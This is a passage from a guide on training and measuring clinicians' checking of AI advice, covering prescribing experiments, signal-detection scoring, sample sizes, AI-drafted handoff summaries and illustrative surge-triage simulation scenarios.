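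Among students who read the page and had no alerts, 35.4% still prescribed the drug. The figure was higher with wrong alerts, but that higher figure comes from only 37 scenarios, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It is unclear how much of this "looking-but-not-seeing" comes from overreliance and how much from ordinary difficulty in applying a drug reference to a patient.

### Time and gaze

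Checking time is easy to record but hard to interpret. In the same experiment, students spent 34% of their time on the drug references when they had no alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Those who prescribed the dangerous drug spent 24.7% of their time on the references, compared with 28.4% for those who avoided it. On a five-minute task, that gap is about 11 seconds. These percentages also leave out every scenario in which the student opened no reference, so they don't cover the people who checked least.

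Time spent checking can fall for reasons unrelated to how carefully people check. When students had eight drugs to prescribe instead of three, the share of time they spent on references dropped from 33.6% to 19.5%. They were still about as likely to open the relevant page, but they had more prescriptions to type. Checking time is a reasonable way to compare two groups on the same case, but it can't show whether a particular doctor checked enough.

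A log of opened pages doesn't show whether anyone read them. Eye-tracking gives better evidence, and Nagendran and colleagues used it with 19 intensive-care doctors in the Imperial College simulation. The screen showed four explanations beside each recommended dose. One described in words how much better the dose was than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying. A third listed the five patient measurements that had counted most, and the fourth listed the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

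The 19 Imperial doctors averaged 75 fixations on the explanations after safe advice and 94 after unsafe advice, but the sample was too small to confirm a difference. Nagendran and colleagues found no sign that the explanations prevented any dangerous doses.

The explanations had little chance to do so because the researchers showed the same ones for a given patient whether the dose was safe or unsafe. Doctors could not have found a flaw that appeared only with the bad advice. The study also had no group without explanations. It gives no reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that every kind is useless. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news report on an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that radiologists did better when a language model gave them step-by-step reasoning. Lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong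 suggestions.

How often the Imperial doctors looked at the AI screen was not strongly related to how far the advice changed their doses. A long look can mean careful checking, confusion or slow reading, and the text explanations took longer to read than the charts. For most hospitals, asking participants at the end of the session to recall the kidney result is a cheaper way than eye tracking to find out who took it in.

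### Asking doctors what they think

After the simulation, the same doctors rated the overall usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A doctor's rating did not match how often she had looked at the explanation for any of the four types. The ratings may still be accurate, because a doctor may get what she needs from a chart in one glance. But a hospital that asked only for ratings would have concluded that the explanations were working well, when the doctors' decisions and gaze gave little evidence of it.

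Trust ratings have a similar weakness. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of them with novices, on whether people follow AI advice when they should. They conclude that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether people do so. For example, someone may report high trust in a system simply because it usually agrees with her.

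Requests for senior help are a behavioural measure, but the Imperial doctors often made them before seeing any AI advice, so a request may reflect a difficult patient rather than a suspicious dose. What the doctor tells the senior is more informative. Unlike "could you look at this patient?", "the dose looks too high for her kidneys" shows that the doctor found the problem.

Changed decisions give a cleaner measure, and 20 of the 22 experiments recorded decisions both before and after the AI's advice. Without the earlier decision, a doctor who would have made the same mistake alone appears to have followed the AI. Researchers can also compare the two decisions to calculate how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong and how often they correct a wrong answer when the AI is right. But asking for a decision first may reduce the overreliance researchers are trying to measure. Instructors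 testing how staff use a tool that shows its answer immediately should keep that timing in the simulation and give a comparison group the same case without AI.

### Telling good advice from bad

Training should lead staff to stop more wrong advice without stopping more right advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these two effects. The measure of discernment is called d′ ("d-prime"):

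d′ = z(share of wrong advice stopped) − z(share of right advice stopped)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A doctor who stops the same percentage of wrong advice as of right advice has a d′ of 0, however high that percentage is.

The Imperial doctors stopped 28.9% of safe recommendations and, as their results by seniority imply, about 81.6% of unsafe ones. Their d′ was therefore 0.90 − (−0.56), or about 1.46. Suppose a training course raised the two rates to 45% and 90%. The course would look successful if only the unsafe advice were reported, but d′ would be 1.28 − (−0.13), or about 1.41. The doctors would be more suspicious of all advice but no better at telling safe from unsafe. If they had reached 90% while still stopping 28.9% of the safe advice, d′ would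 have risen to about 1.84.

A second number, the response bias, measures the general readiness to refuse. It is the average of the same two z values and is positive when someone leans towards refusing. In this example, it would rise from 0.17 to 0.58.

The downside of this suspicion depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and doctors stopped recommendations at the rates above, then after the course they would stop about 18 of the wrong ones instead of 16, and 441 of the right ones instead of 283. They would refuse more than 90 extra pieces of good advice for each extra error they caught. This might be acceptable if refusing takes a minute and the doctor's own dose is just as good. It would not be worth it if refusing delayed antibiotics.

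Estimating d′ precisely takes many decisions. With as many as the Imperial doctors made, the margin of error is about 0.4 in either direction, even before allowing for the fact that each doctor made several of them. For one doctor, d′ is almost meaningless. A doctor who stops both of two unsafe recommendations has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Statisticians avoid this by adding half a decision to each count, but one different answer can still change the result greatly. If the same doctor also stopped one of four safe recommendations, d′ would be 1.49, but it would fall to 0.52 if they had stopped only one of the unsafe ones. Instructors should calculate d′ for groups and use individual decisions only for discussion.

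### When scepticism pays

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue against uniform scepticism towards AI. Data from people who received AI advice allow a rough test of this view. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten sets of two-option decisions, including skin-cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and the detection of faked videos. A minority of the participants were doctors.

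The AI was right in 77% of cases overall. When it disagreed with someone's own judgement, people took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and refused it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Someone who saw only the 80% figure would think people were handling AI well.

The AI contradicted the person with right advice in about 21% of all cases and with wrong advice in about 13%. In 1,000 cases, people would lose about 139 correct answers by refusing good advice and only 26 by accepting bad advice. Refusing every time would have saved those 26 but lost the 71 they gained by accepting good advice, so uniform scepticism would have made people less accurate on these tasks, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would expect. Accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have produced more correct answers than the participants' own choices did.

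In Berger and colleagues' mathematical model, clinicians do better to lean towards accepting advice only if the AI is more accurate than they are. A nurse may be right to doubt most alerts from a tool as inaccurate as the Epic Sepsis Model. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equal, whereas a fatal overdose is far worse than a slightly low dose that the doctor can correct an hour later. The argument against uniform scepticism still holds, but staff need to know how accurate each tool is and which of its errors are dangerous.

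Scepticism can also mean checking more without refusing more. A doctor who checks every output and accepts the sound ones loses time but no good advice. One way to save that time is to direct her attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, tested this approach in a randomised trial. Seventy-two physicians worked through six written cases with ChatGPT available and deliberate errors in three of its recommendations. About half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models.

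Physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging evidence for matching scrutiny to risk, although it comes from changing the tool, not from training. The preprint's summary gives only one overall score, so it doesn't show whether physicians rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both.

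### How many people a study needs

A hospital that wants to know whether its training reduces commission errors needs more participants than most simulation centres can easily recruit. Suppose 40% of untrained staff accept a planted error and the hospital hopes that training will halve this to 20%. Each person meets one error, so each contributes a single yes or no. The number needed in each group is

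n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.20 and p̄ is their average, 0.30. The 1.96 sets the usual two-sided 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The answer is about 82 people per group, or 164 altogether. If training only reduced errors from 40% to 30%, the hospital would need about 356 per group.

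In a study with 30 people in each group, a course that halved errors would produce a statistically significant result only about 4 times in 10. A small study that finds no benefit is therefore weak evidence that training fails.

Planting several errors per person reduces the number of people the study needs, but not proportionally, because a careful person tends to be careful each time. In the prescribing experiment, differences between students accounted for 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent on references. If errors followed the same pattern, four per person would provide as much information as about 2.4 independent ones, and the hospital would need about 35 people per group instead of 82. But only the first error would come as a surprise, so the study would partly measure how people behave once they are suspicious.

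Using the verification score also reduces the number of participants needed, because it records how much each person checked. If scores typically vary by 0.25 around the average, about 26 people per group are enough to detect a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. A hospital could reasonably use the score as its main measure in a small study, provided it doesn't claim that errors fell by the same proportion, because the students who opened the right page and still prescribed the dangerous drug would have had perfect scores.

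## Handoff scenarios

In a handoff, both the sender, who is leaving, and the receiver, who is taking over, have a chance to catch an AI error, but each can reasonably assume that the other has checked. Instructors therefore have to score two people who influence each other's checking. They also need to plant the kinds of error that real AI-written summaries contain.

### How an error passes from one shift to the next

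Suppose an AI system drafts the evening summary for a man with a kidney infection and leaves out that the laboratory is still testing his blood for bacteria. The day doctor, who has looked after him since morning, skims the draft and doesn't notice the omission because she already knows about the test. The night doctor sees her name on the summary and assumes she read it carefully. At 3 a.m. he bases his own note on it. The next AI draft draws on both documents, neither of which mentions the test. Nobody will know to look for the result unless they happen to open the laboratory page.

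The evidence covers only parts of this path and is clearest for editing under time pressure. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) gave ten junior doctors in New York two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by an AI system and the other by the patient's own doctors. The junior doctors had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing who had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

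Senior doctors then made 200 comparisons of the edited versions. They judged that the doctors' version had less false or invented content in 52, the AI version had less in 19, and there was no difference in 129. Most of the differences were slight.

A cautious reading of this result is that three minutes of editing leaves some errors in a fluent text, whoever wrote it. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, connects the result with automation bias. But the editors didn't know which texts an AI had written, so they couldn't have trusted a text for that reason. The senior doctors also rated only the edited versions, so the AI drafts may have started with more errors.

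Editing can also remove information that the receiver needs. In a Korean experiment summarised in the urgent-care journal JUCM, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without AI drafts. The drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before the physicians edited them and 4.23 afterwards, which was still higher than the 4.03 for notes written without AI.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

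Omissions from a summary are harder to find than false statements. If a summary gives a patient's potassium as 4.1, the reader can check that figure on one page of the record. To find an omission, the reader has to go through the record, decide which facts matter and see whether the summary contains each of them. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) put the notes for one hospital stay at about 580 sentences, and reading that many for every patient would defeat the purpose of having a summary.

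If a handoff summary omits that an anticoagulant (a drug that makes blood less likely to clot) was stopped, it still reads smoothly, and a receiver who has never met the patient has no reason to ask about the drug. An omitted pending result is even harder to notice, because the record doesn't yet contain a number that someone might spot.

Some safeguards help much more with false statements than with omissions. After the New York study, the hospital linked every fact in its AI summaries to the note it came from, so readers can quickly check a suspicious fact, but a missing fact has no link to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) suggests that software that checks AI notes has the same weakness.

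### Errors in AI-written summaries

In an early evaluation of AI-written handoff notes, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, 2024) trained Llama-2, a language model from 2023, on records from a New York emergency department to write the note that goes with a patient to the ward. Three emergency physicians each rated the AI's note and the original physician's note for the same 50 patients. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI notes averaged 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, while the physicians' notes averaged 4.36 and 4.50.

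Raters never gave the AI or physicians' notes the lowest safety score, which meant a life-threatening risk. They gave the AI notes the second-lowest score 13 times for missing information and 11 times for faulty logic, but never gave physicians' notes that score for either reason. Invented facts were rare, and raters considered them mildly risky at most.

Hartman and colleagues also report a "rate of incorrectness" of 9.6% for the AI notes and 2.0% for the physicians' notes. The average correctness scores (4.52 and 4.90 out of 5) fell short of the maximum by the same percentages, so these figures don't seem to be the share of notes with an error. Raters took at least one point off for correctness in 35% of their ratings of AI notes and 9% of their ratings of physicians' notes. The three raters had helped build the system, which could have biased them in its favour. The AI notes scored higher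 than the physicians' notes on standard automated measures of summary quality, but the raters found the opposite.

More recent systems seem to make fewer false statements, but they still leave things out. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing who had written which. They rated the AI's summaries as similarly correct, more concise and less complete. The two clinicians reviewing each pair both trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

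*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians who used AI summaries of patient records. Lin and colleagues counted 46 omissions and 5 invented statements reported in those comments. One false statement described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", which could have changed the treatment.

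The contrast between two Stanford evaluations suggests that doctors overlook many omissions in AI-drafted discharge summaries. Eleven hospital doctors there used the summaries for ten weeks (TechTarget, *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*). They reported some omissions and inaccuracies but generally rated the summaries as low risk (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*).

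Lin and colleagues used the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to summarise 25 hospital stays, then used software to search the notes for important sentences that the summaries didn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten of these sentences per summary and agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

That figure is probably somewhat too high as a measure of serious omissions. The clinicians saw no decoys, so we can't tell how readily they would have called any missing sentence an omission, and each candidate came with a short AI-written explanation that may have swayed them. They also often disagreed, with both confirming only 71 of the 141 candidates that at least one of them confirmed. The designer of a simulated handoff needs an omission that every reviewer considers serious, and software of this kind could supply realistic ones from the hospital's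 own summaries.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an evaluation using invented primary-care records, found that the AI omitted important information less often than clinicians did. A September 2026 review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, found the evidence on AI-written medical reports too varied for firm conclusions about safety. There is a case for training senders and receivers even if the AI is no worse than a colleague, because a doctor who signs a draft can skip thinking about what the next doctor needs, which she would have to do if she wrote the summary herself.

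### I-PASS and the read-back

The evening handoff is especially risky because the night doctor covers more patients, knows few of them and has less senior supervision. Hospitals had a structured handoff method, I-PASS, named for the initials of its five steps, long before AI wrote any handoff text.

| Step | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness severity | The sender describes how sick the patient is | "Stable, but keep an eye on him" |
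| Patient summary | The sender gives the reason for admission, events so far and the plan | "Kidney infection, on antibiotics since Monday" |
| Action list | The sender lists what the receiver has to do, and when | "Look up his blood culture at ten" |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | The sender explains what could go wrong and how to respond | "If his blood pressure drops, give fluid and call the registrar" |
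| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the main points and asks questions | "So I'm checking the culture at ten, and fluid if his pressure drops?" |

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared medical errors at nine hospitals in the six months before and the six months after they introduced I-PASS, a handoff program. Junior pediatric doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play and simulation, and senior doctors watched real handoffs and gave feedback.

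Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison group, so something else could have caused part of the improvement. But the rate of unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Medication errors, the largest category, hardly changed (from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions). This matters here because a drug change is among the most dangerous things an AI summary can leave out.

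*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) studied a later programme for orthopaedic surgeons and found better handoffs after 18 months but no significant change in readmissions. Together, the two studies give good evidence that training can change how doctors hand over patients and weaker evidence that patients benefit, but neither tested AI-written summaries.

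The receiver's synthesis, or read-back, is the natural point for verification because both people are present and the sender is listening for mistakes. If an AI draft gives the wrong antibiotic and the receiver repeats it, the sender has a good chance of catching the error, but only by comparing the read-back with memory or the record. A sender who follows along in the AI draft will see that the read-back matches it and confirm the wrong antibiotic.

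Even a careful read-back can miss errors and omissions in the AI's draft. If a fact is missing from the draft, neither doctor will mention it unless the sender remembers it. She also can't correct a false statement that she believes herself, perhaps because she took over the patient only that afternoon or read the same wrong note that the AI copied. A read-back usually covers only the few points the doctors discussed, so an error further down the written summary may go unread until the night doctor needs that information.

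Receivers could check for the most common omissions by ending each read-back with two fixed questions, "What results are we waiting for?" and "What did you start or stop today?" The sender would answer from the results page and the drug chart instead of the draft. Instructors could try this suggestion in a simulation. It would probably add less than a minute per patient.

### Simulations with AI-written handoff notes

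The closest simulation comes from the University of California, Los Angeles. Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, had ten pairs of medical students and first-year doctors hand over patients from the operating room to intensive care. In each pair, one person played the surgeon and the other the anaesthetist. Each pair did one handoff with a paper checklist and one with an AI system that listened, wrote a structured note and listed the checklist items nobody had mentioned.

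The AI made mistakes without the researchers planting any. When two of the researchers read five test cases aloud, the AI's five notes contained 18 mistakes, including seven wrong facts and five omissions. One mistake was replacing phenylephrine with ephedrine, a different drug for raising blood pressure. An educator who helped design the system thought these errors were useful because learners "need to see the AI make mistakes".

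Afterwards, the trainees gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 when asked whether they could tell accurate from inaccurate content in the AI's note. But Jalilian and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the trainees caught, and the AI wrote its note after the handoff, so nobody had to act on it. The study shows that such sessions are practical and that trainees like them, but it doesn't show that they reduce overreliance.

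Self-ratings deserve particular caution here. In a study described in Medical Economics, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, and some of the drafts contained errors. Three-quarters of the physicians believed the drafts were safe to use, although physicians had missed errors in them.

A randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania is expected to include about 90 hospital doctors. Half will get AI-drafted handoffs that they must review, and the other half will write theirs as usual. According to FindATrial's *Intelligent LLM-assisted structured handoffs for inpatient hospitalists*, the trial will test whether the drafts save writing time and reduce exhaustion. Those outcomes don't measure how many errors in the drafts the doctors fail to correct.

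### A worked scenario

The following scenario is illustrative and has not been tested as an exercise. Two junior doctors on a medical ward have twelve minutes for the handoff of five patients. That is 2.4 minutes per patient, the average in the I-PASS hospitals before training.

The sender needs to know the patients before she can skim a draft the way a real day doctor would. The Los Angeles trainees stuck closely to their scripts, which made their handoffs unusually complete. This sender instead works through a 20-minute "day shift". A nurse tells her that Mrs B, who has pneumonia, has passed black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut. On a senior doctor's advice, the sender stops Mrs B's apixaban, the anticoagulant she takes for an irregular heartbeat. The sender also sets an oxygen target of 88–92% for Mr D, whose chronic lung disease makes too much oxygen dangerous. She then has five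 minutes to review and sign five AI-drafted summaries, three of which are correct.

| | Mrs B: planted omission | Mr D: planted false statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI summary | Covers the pneumonia and irregular heartbeat but leaves out the black stools and the decision to stop apixaban | Gives the oxygen target as 94–98% |
| What the sender can see | The draft and the full record; she also remembers stopping the drug | The draft and the full record; she also remembers setting the target |
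| What the receiver can see | The signed summary and, if she opens it, the full record | The signed summary and, if she opens it, the full record |
| Entries that expose the error | The 2.10 p.m. note and the stopped drug on the drug chart | The oxygen prescription on the drug chart |
| What happens at night | A nurse says Mrs B usually takes apixaban at ten and asks for a prescription | A nurse reports that Mr D's oxygen level is 90% |
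| If the error survives | The receiver may prescribe apixaban, and Mrs B bleeds heavily | The receiver may give more oxygen, and Mr D becomes drowsy as carbon dioxide builds up in his blood |

While the doctors are discussing Mrs B, a nurse asks the sender to sign an urgent prescription. During Mr D's handoff, the receiver gets a phone call about a new admission. For half of the pairs, the instructor moves both interruptions to patients whose summaries are correct. Comparing the two groups shows whether the interruptions made the errors harder to catch.

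After the handoff, the receiver works a short night shift in which two calls from the nurse give her another chance to check. If she opens Mrs B's drug chart before prescribing, she will see that the day team stopped apixaban. If she prescribes it anyway, the instructor moves the clock forward to 2 a.m., when Mrs B's blood pressure is falling, and lets her work out why.

For each of the five patients, the instructor lists three pages that could expose an error: the day's notes, the drug chart and the results. Each doctor's verification score is the share of these 15 pages she opens in time. The sender's cutoff is when she signs, and the receiver's is the end of the handoff. The instructor also records which planted errors each doctor corrected, whether she changed anything that was correct, and what the receiver did at night. For comparison, some pairs should work with five correct summaries,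 because a few tired receivers might prescribe apixaban whatever the summary contained.

Suppose the sender opens six pages, scoring 0.40, and corrects the oxygen target but not the omission. The receiver opens three, scoring 0.20, and accurately reads back Mrs B's summary, and the sender agrees with it. At ten, the receiver opens the drug chart and refuses to prescribe apixaban. No patient is harmed, but the scores show that one of the two errors was not corrected during the handoff and that a check at the bedside caught it.

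### Training senders, receivers or pairs

Senders are the best people to catch omissions because they can notice a missing fact without searching for it. Correcting the summary before signing also protects everyone who reads it later. But senders are tired and about to go home, and the knowledge that helps them notice a gap also lets them fill it in mentally without realising. Training should have them recall the day's main changes before opening the draft, then check that the draft includes each one.

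Receivers have more reason to be careful, because they will act on the summary. They can check a drug or a target against the record, but they don't have time to read five records in full. They need practice choosing what to look up and asking questions that the sender can't answer by reading the draft aloud.

Clinicians can practise the read-back only in pairs, which is a strong argument for training them together. But experiments with aircrews give little support to the idea that two people will catch more errors than one. Studying pairs also requires more people. If the hospital judges success by whether an error remains after the handoff, each pair provides one result, so a study that needed 82 people per group would need 82 pairs per group.

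Pairs are also a poor way to measure receivers, because a receiver sees only the errors her partner missed, and a careful sender may leave none. For measurement, an actor should play the sender and let both errors through, so that every receiver faces the same test. Real pairs make more sense for teaching. They should swap roles and repeat the exercise with new patients, since most junior doctors take over patients at the start of a shift and hand them over at the end.

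## Emergency surge scenarios

In a surge, patients arrive faster than staff can assess them in the usual way, for example after a coach crash or early in an epidemic. Staff must first triage patients, or sort them by how urgently they need care. The triage nurse also has a ringing phone and relatives asking questions. If software has already given every patient an urgency level, checking those levels is the easiest task to drop, because nobody complains if the nurse skips it.

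### Why competing tasks reduce checking

The first experimental evidence of this effect came from a flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, that share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

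After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at spotting its failures than people using one with variable reliability. When watching the system was their only task, people spotted failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied, so they evidently could do the monitoring but did it badly when they had other work. Some of the people with a constant routine had a consistently poor one, so constant reliability may lead to complacency even when accuracy is low.

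An instructor should therefore give participants real competing work and let the AI perform steadily for about 20 minutes before it fails. Scattering errors throughout the session would be more like the variable routine, which people monitored better.

### Load and time pressure in clinical experiments

Results from clinical experiments are less clear. In the prescribing experiment with 120 medical students, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*) also varied how demanding the cases were. Simple cases had three drugs to prescribe and six pieces of information that might matter, while complex ones had eight drugs and 17 pieces. In some of the simple cases, a dose calculation interrupted students while they were reading about a drug. The table shows how often students missed the dangerous drug.

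| | Simple | Simple, with interruption | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No alerts | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Correct alerts | 7.5% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| Wrong alerts | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |

Neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed how often wrong alerts misled students. Even more unexpectedly, a later analysis of the same experiment, which Lyell and colleagues summarise, found that students who missed the dangerous drug had experienced a lower cognitive load (the mental effort a task takes) than students who avoided it. One plausible reason is that checking takes effort, so people who skip it find the task easier. Low effort may therefore be a sign of overreliance, and instructors shouldn't assume that a calm participant is being careful.

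These results don't show that a surge is harmless. When the alerts were wrong, students missed nearly 80% of the dangerous drugs even in simple cases, so extra load could add few further misses. Students could also partly make up for a harder case by taking longer (a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds for complex cases, compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple ones), whereas a triage nurse with a queue can't double the time she spends on each patient.

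Interruptions did affect nurses giving chemotherapy in a simulation that involved no AI. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* reports that interrupted nurses made more mistakes setting infusion pumps and missed several kinds of error when verifying drugs. Nurses at a bedside have to remember where they were in a sequence of steps, and triage is closer to that than to the students' task, in which the screen still showed the information after an interruption.

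Time pressure has had mixed effects too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The staff first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from a working AI system. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

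The researchers counted how often someone's estimate moved from the correct side of a 25% cut-off, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, to the wrong side when the AI prediction was wrong. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. The 280 include images on which the AI was right, so 7% isn't the chance of following a wrong prediction. Some of the 19 estimates in each condition might also have changed after two weeks without any AI.

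The countdown made people rely on the AI more. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's figure) to 1 (adopting it). When the AI led them across the cut-off, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because the errors varied so widely that chance could easily produce an 8-point difference between two sets of 19 errors.

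Relying on the AI also protected them somewhat. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. Relying more on a good tool when time is short can be sensible, as long as staff still look at the patients it is most likely to get wrong.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an earlier account of the experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) point out that real deadlines come from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A surge scenario should therefore use a growing queue, which also lets participants decide where to spend their time.

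### How often AI triage is wrong

Emergency departments commonly sort patients into five levels, from 1 (needs treatment immediately) to 5 (can safely wait). Undertriage means giving a patient too low an urgency, and overtriage means giving one that is too high. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that AI triage agreed with expert nurses in 76% to 92% of cases. At those rates, a nurse would disagree with the AI about 8% to 24% of patients, though the nurse would not always be right. The review also cites a Chinese department where average triage time fell by 23%.

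Published undertriage rates vary widely. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, cites one study with a rate of 8.9% and reports that few tools have been tested at several hospitals. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found undertriage of 2% to 17.2% and overtriage of 8% to 29%. Definitions may partly explain that spread, since the study with the lowest rate used a stricter definition based on harm. Another study in the same review found that patients reached appropriate care sooner during the COVID-19 surge.

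Chatbot triage errors may be most common at the middle levels of urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on written psychiatric cases with four levels of urgency. The chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies but correctly rated only 19.6% of cases at the second-lowest level. Clinicians also agreed with each other less about the two middle levels, so some of these errors are debatable. A planted error in a simulation is therefore a fairer test if it rates the patient two levels too low instead of one.

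These rates describe the tools and don't measure how many wrong triage levels nurses catch. Strong and colleagues found positive results in 17 of 20 studies of AI in screening and triage, but such studies mostly measured outcomes such as speed and detection. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* notes that nurses remain accountable for the final decision, which they make with incomplete information and a heavy workload.

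### How a surge can make the AI worse

A surge changes which patients come through the door, and this alone can make an AI level less trustworthy. Suppose a tool recognises 90% of patients who need urgent care and correctly gives a low rating to 80% of those who don't. The chance that a patient with a low rating needs urgent care is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

where p is the share of all arrivals who need urgent care, s is 0.90 and c is 0.80. On a quiet day with 10 urgent patients in every 100, about 1 low rating in 73 is wrong. If a surge raises the number to 30 in every 100, it is about 1 in 20. The tool works exactly as before, but a nurse who trusts its low ratings as much as she did last week is now taking nearly four times the risk.

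The tool can also become less accurate if the new patients differ from those in its training data, a problem called dataset shift. A model trained to recognise ordinary chest infections might misjudge people exposed to a chemical leak, and it might do worse with all patients if busy staff enter fewer vital signs.

The first wave of COVID-19 shows how quickly an AI system's output can change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

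Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a working model should have flagged a larger share of them. But even correct alerts are of little use to staff who can't respond to them. University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that "there is a limit to the capacity to respond to model-driven alerts".

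*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports that clinicians already override 49% to 96% of alerts about their orders, often with good reason. One explanation of alert fatigue is that people receive too much information and have too little time to deal with it, and a surge worsens both problems. An instructor could reproduce this by doubling the number of alerts halfway through a scenario without making them less accurate.

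### A worked scenario: twelve arrivals in thirty minutes

In this illustrative scenario, one triage nurse receives twelve patients, one every two and a half minutes, and each arrives with a triage level assigned by an AI system. Ten of the twelve levels are correct.

The ninth patient, who arrives at minute 20, is a 71-year-old man with diabetes. The AI rates him level 4 because the receptionist typed "vomiting since breakfast" and his first pulse reading was normal. He should be level 2 because he is having a heart attack, which may cause little or no chest pain in people with diabetes. If the nurse looks at him, retakes his pulse and asks about pain, she finds that he is grey and sweating, with a pulse of 44 and an aching jaw.

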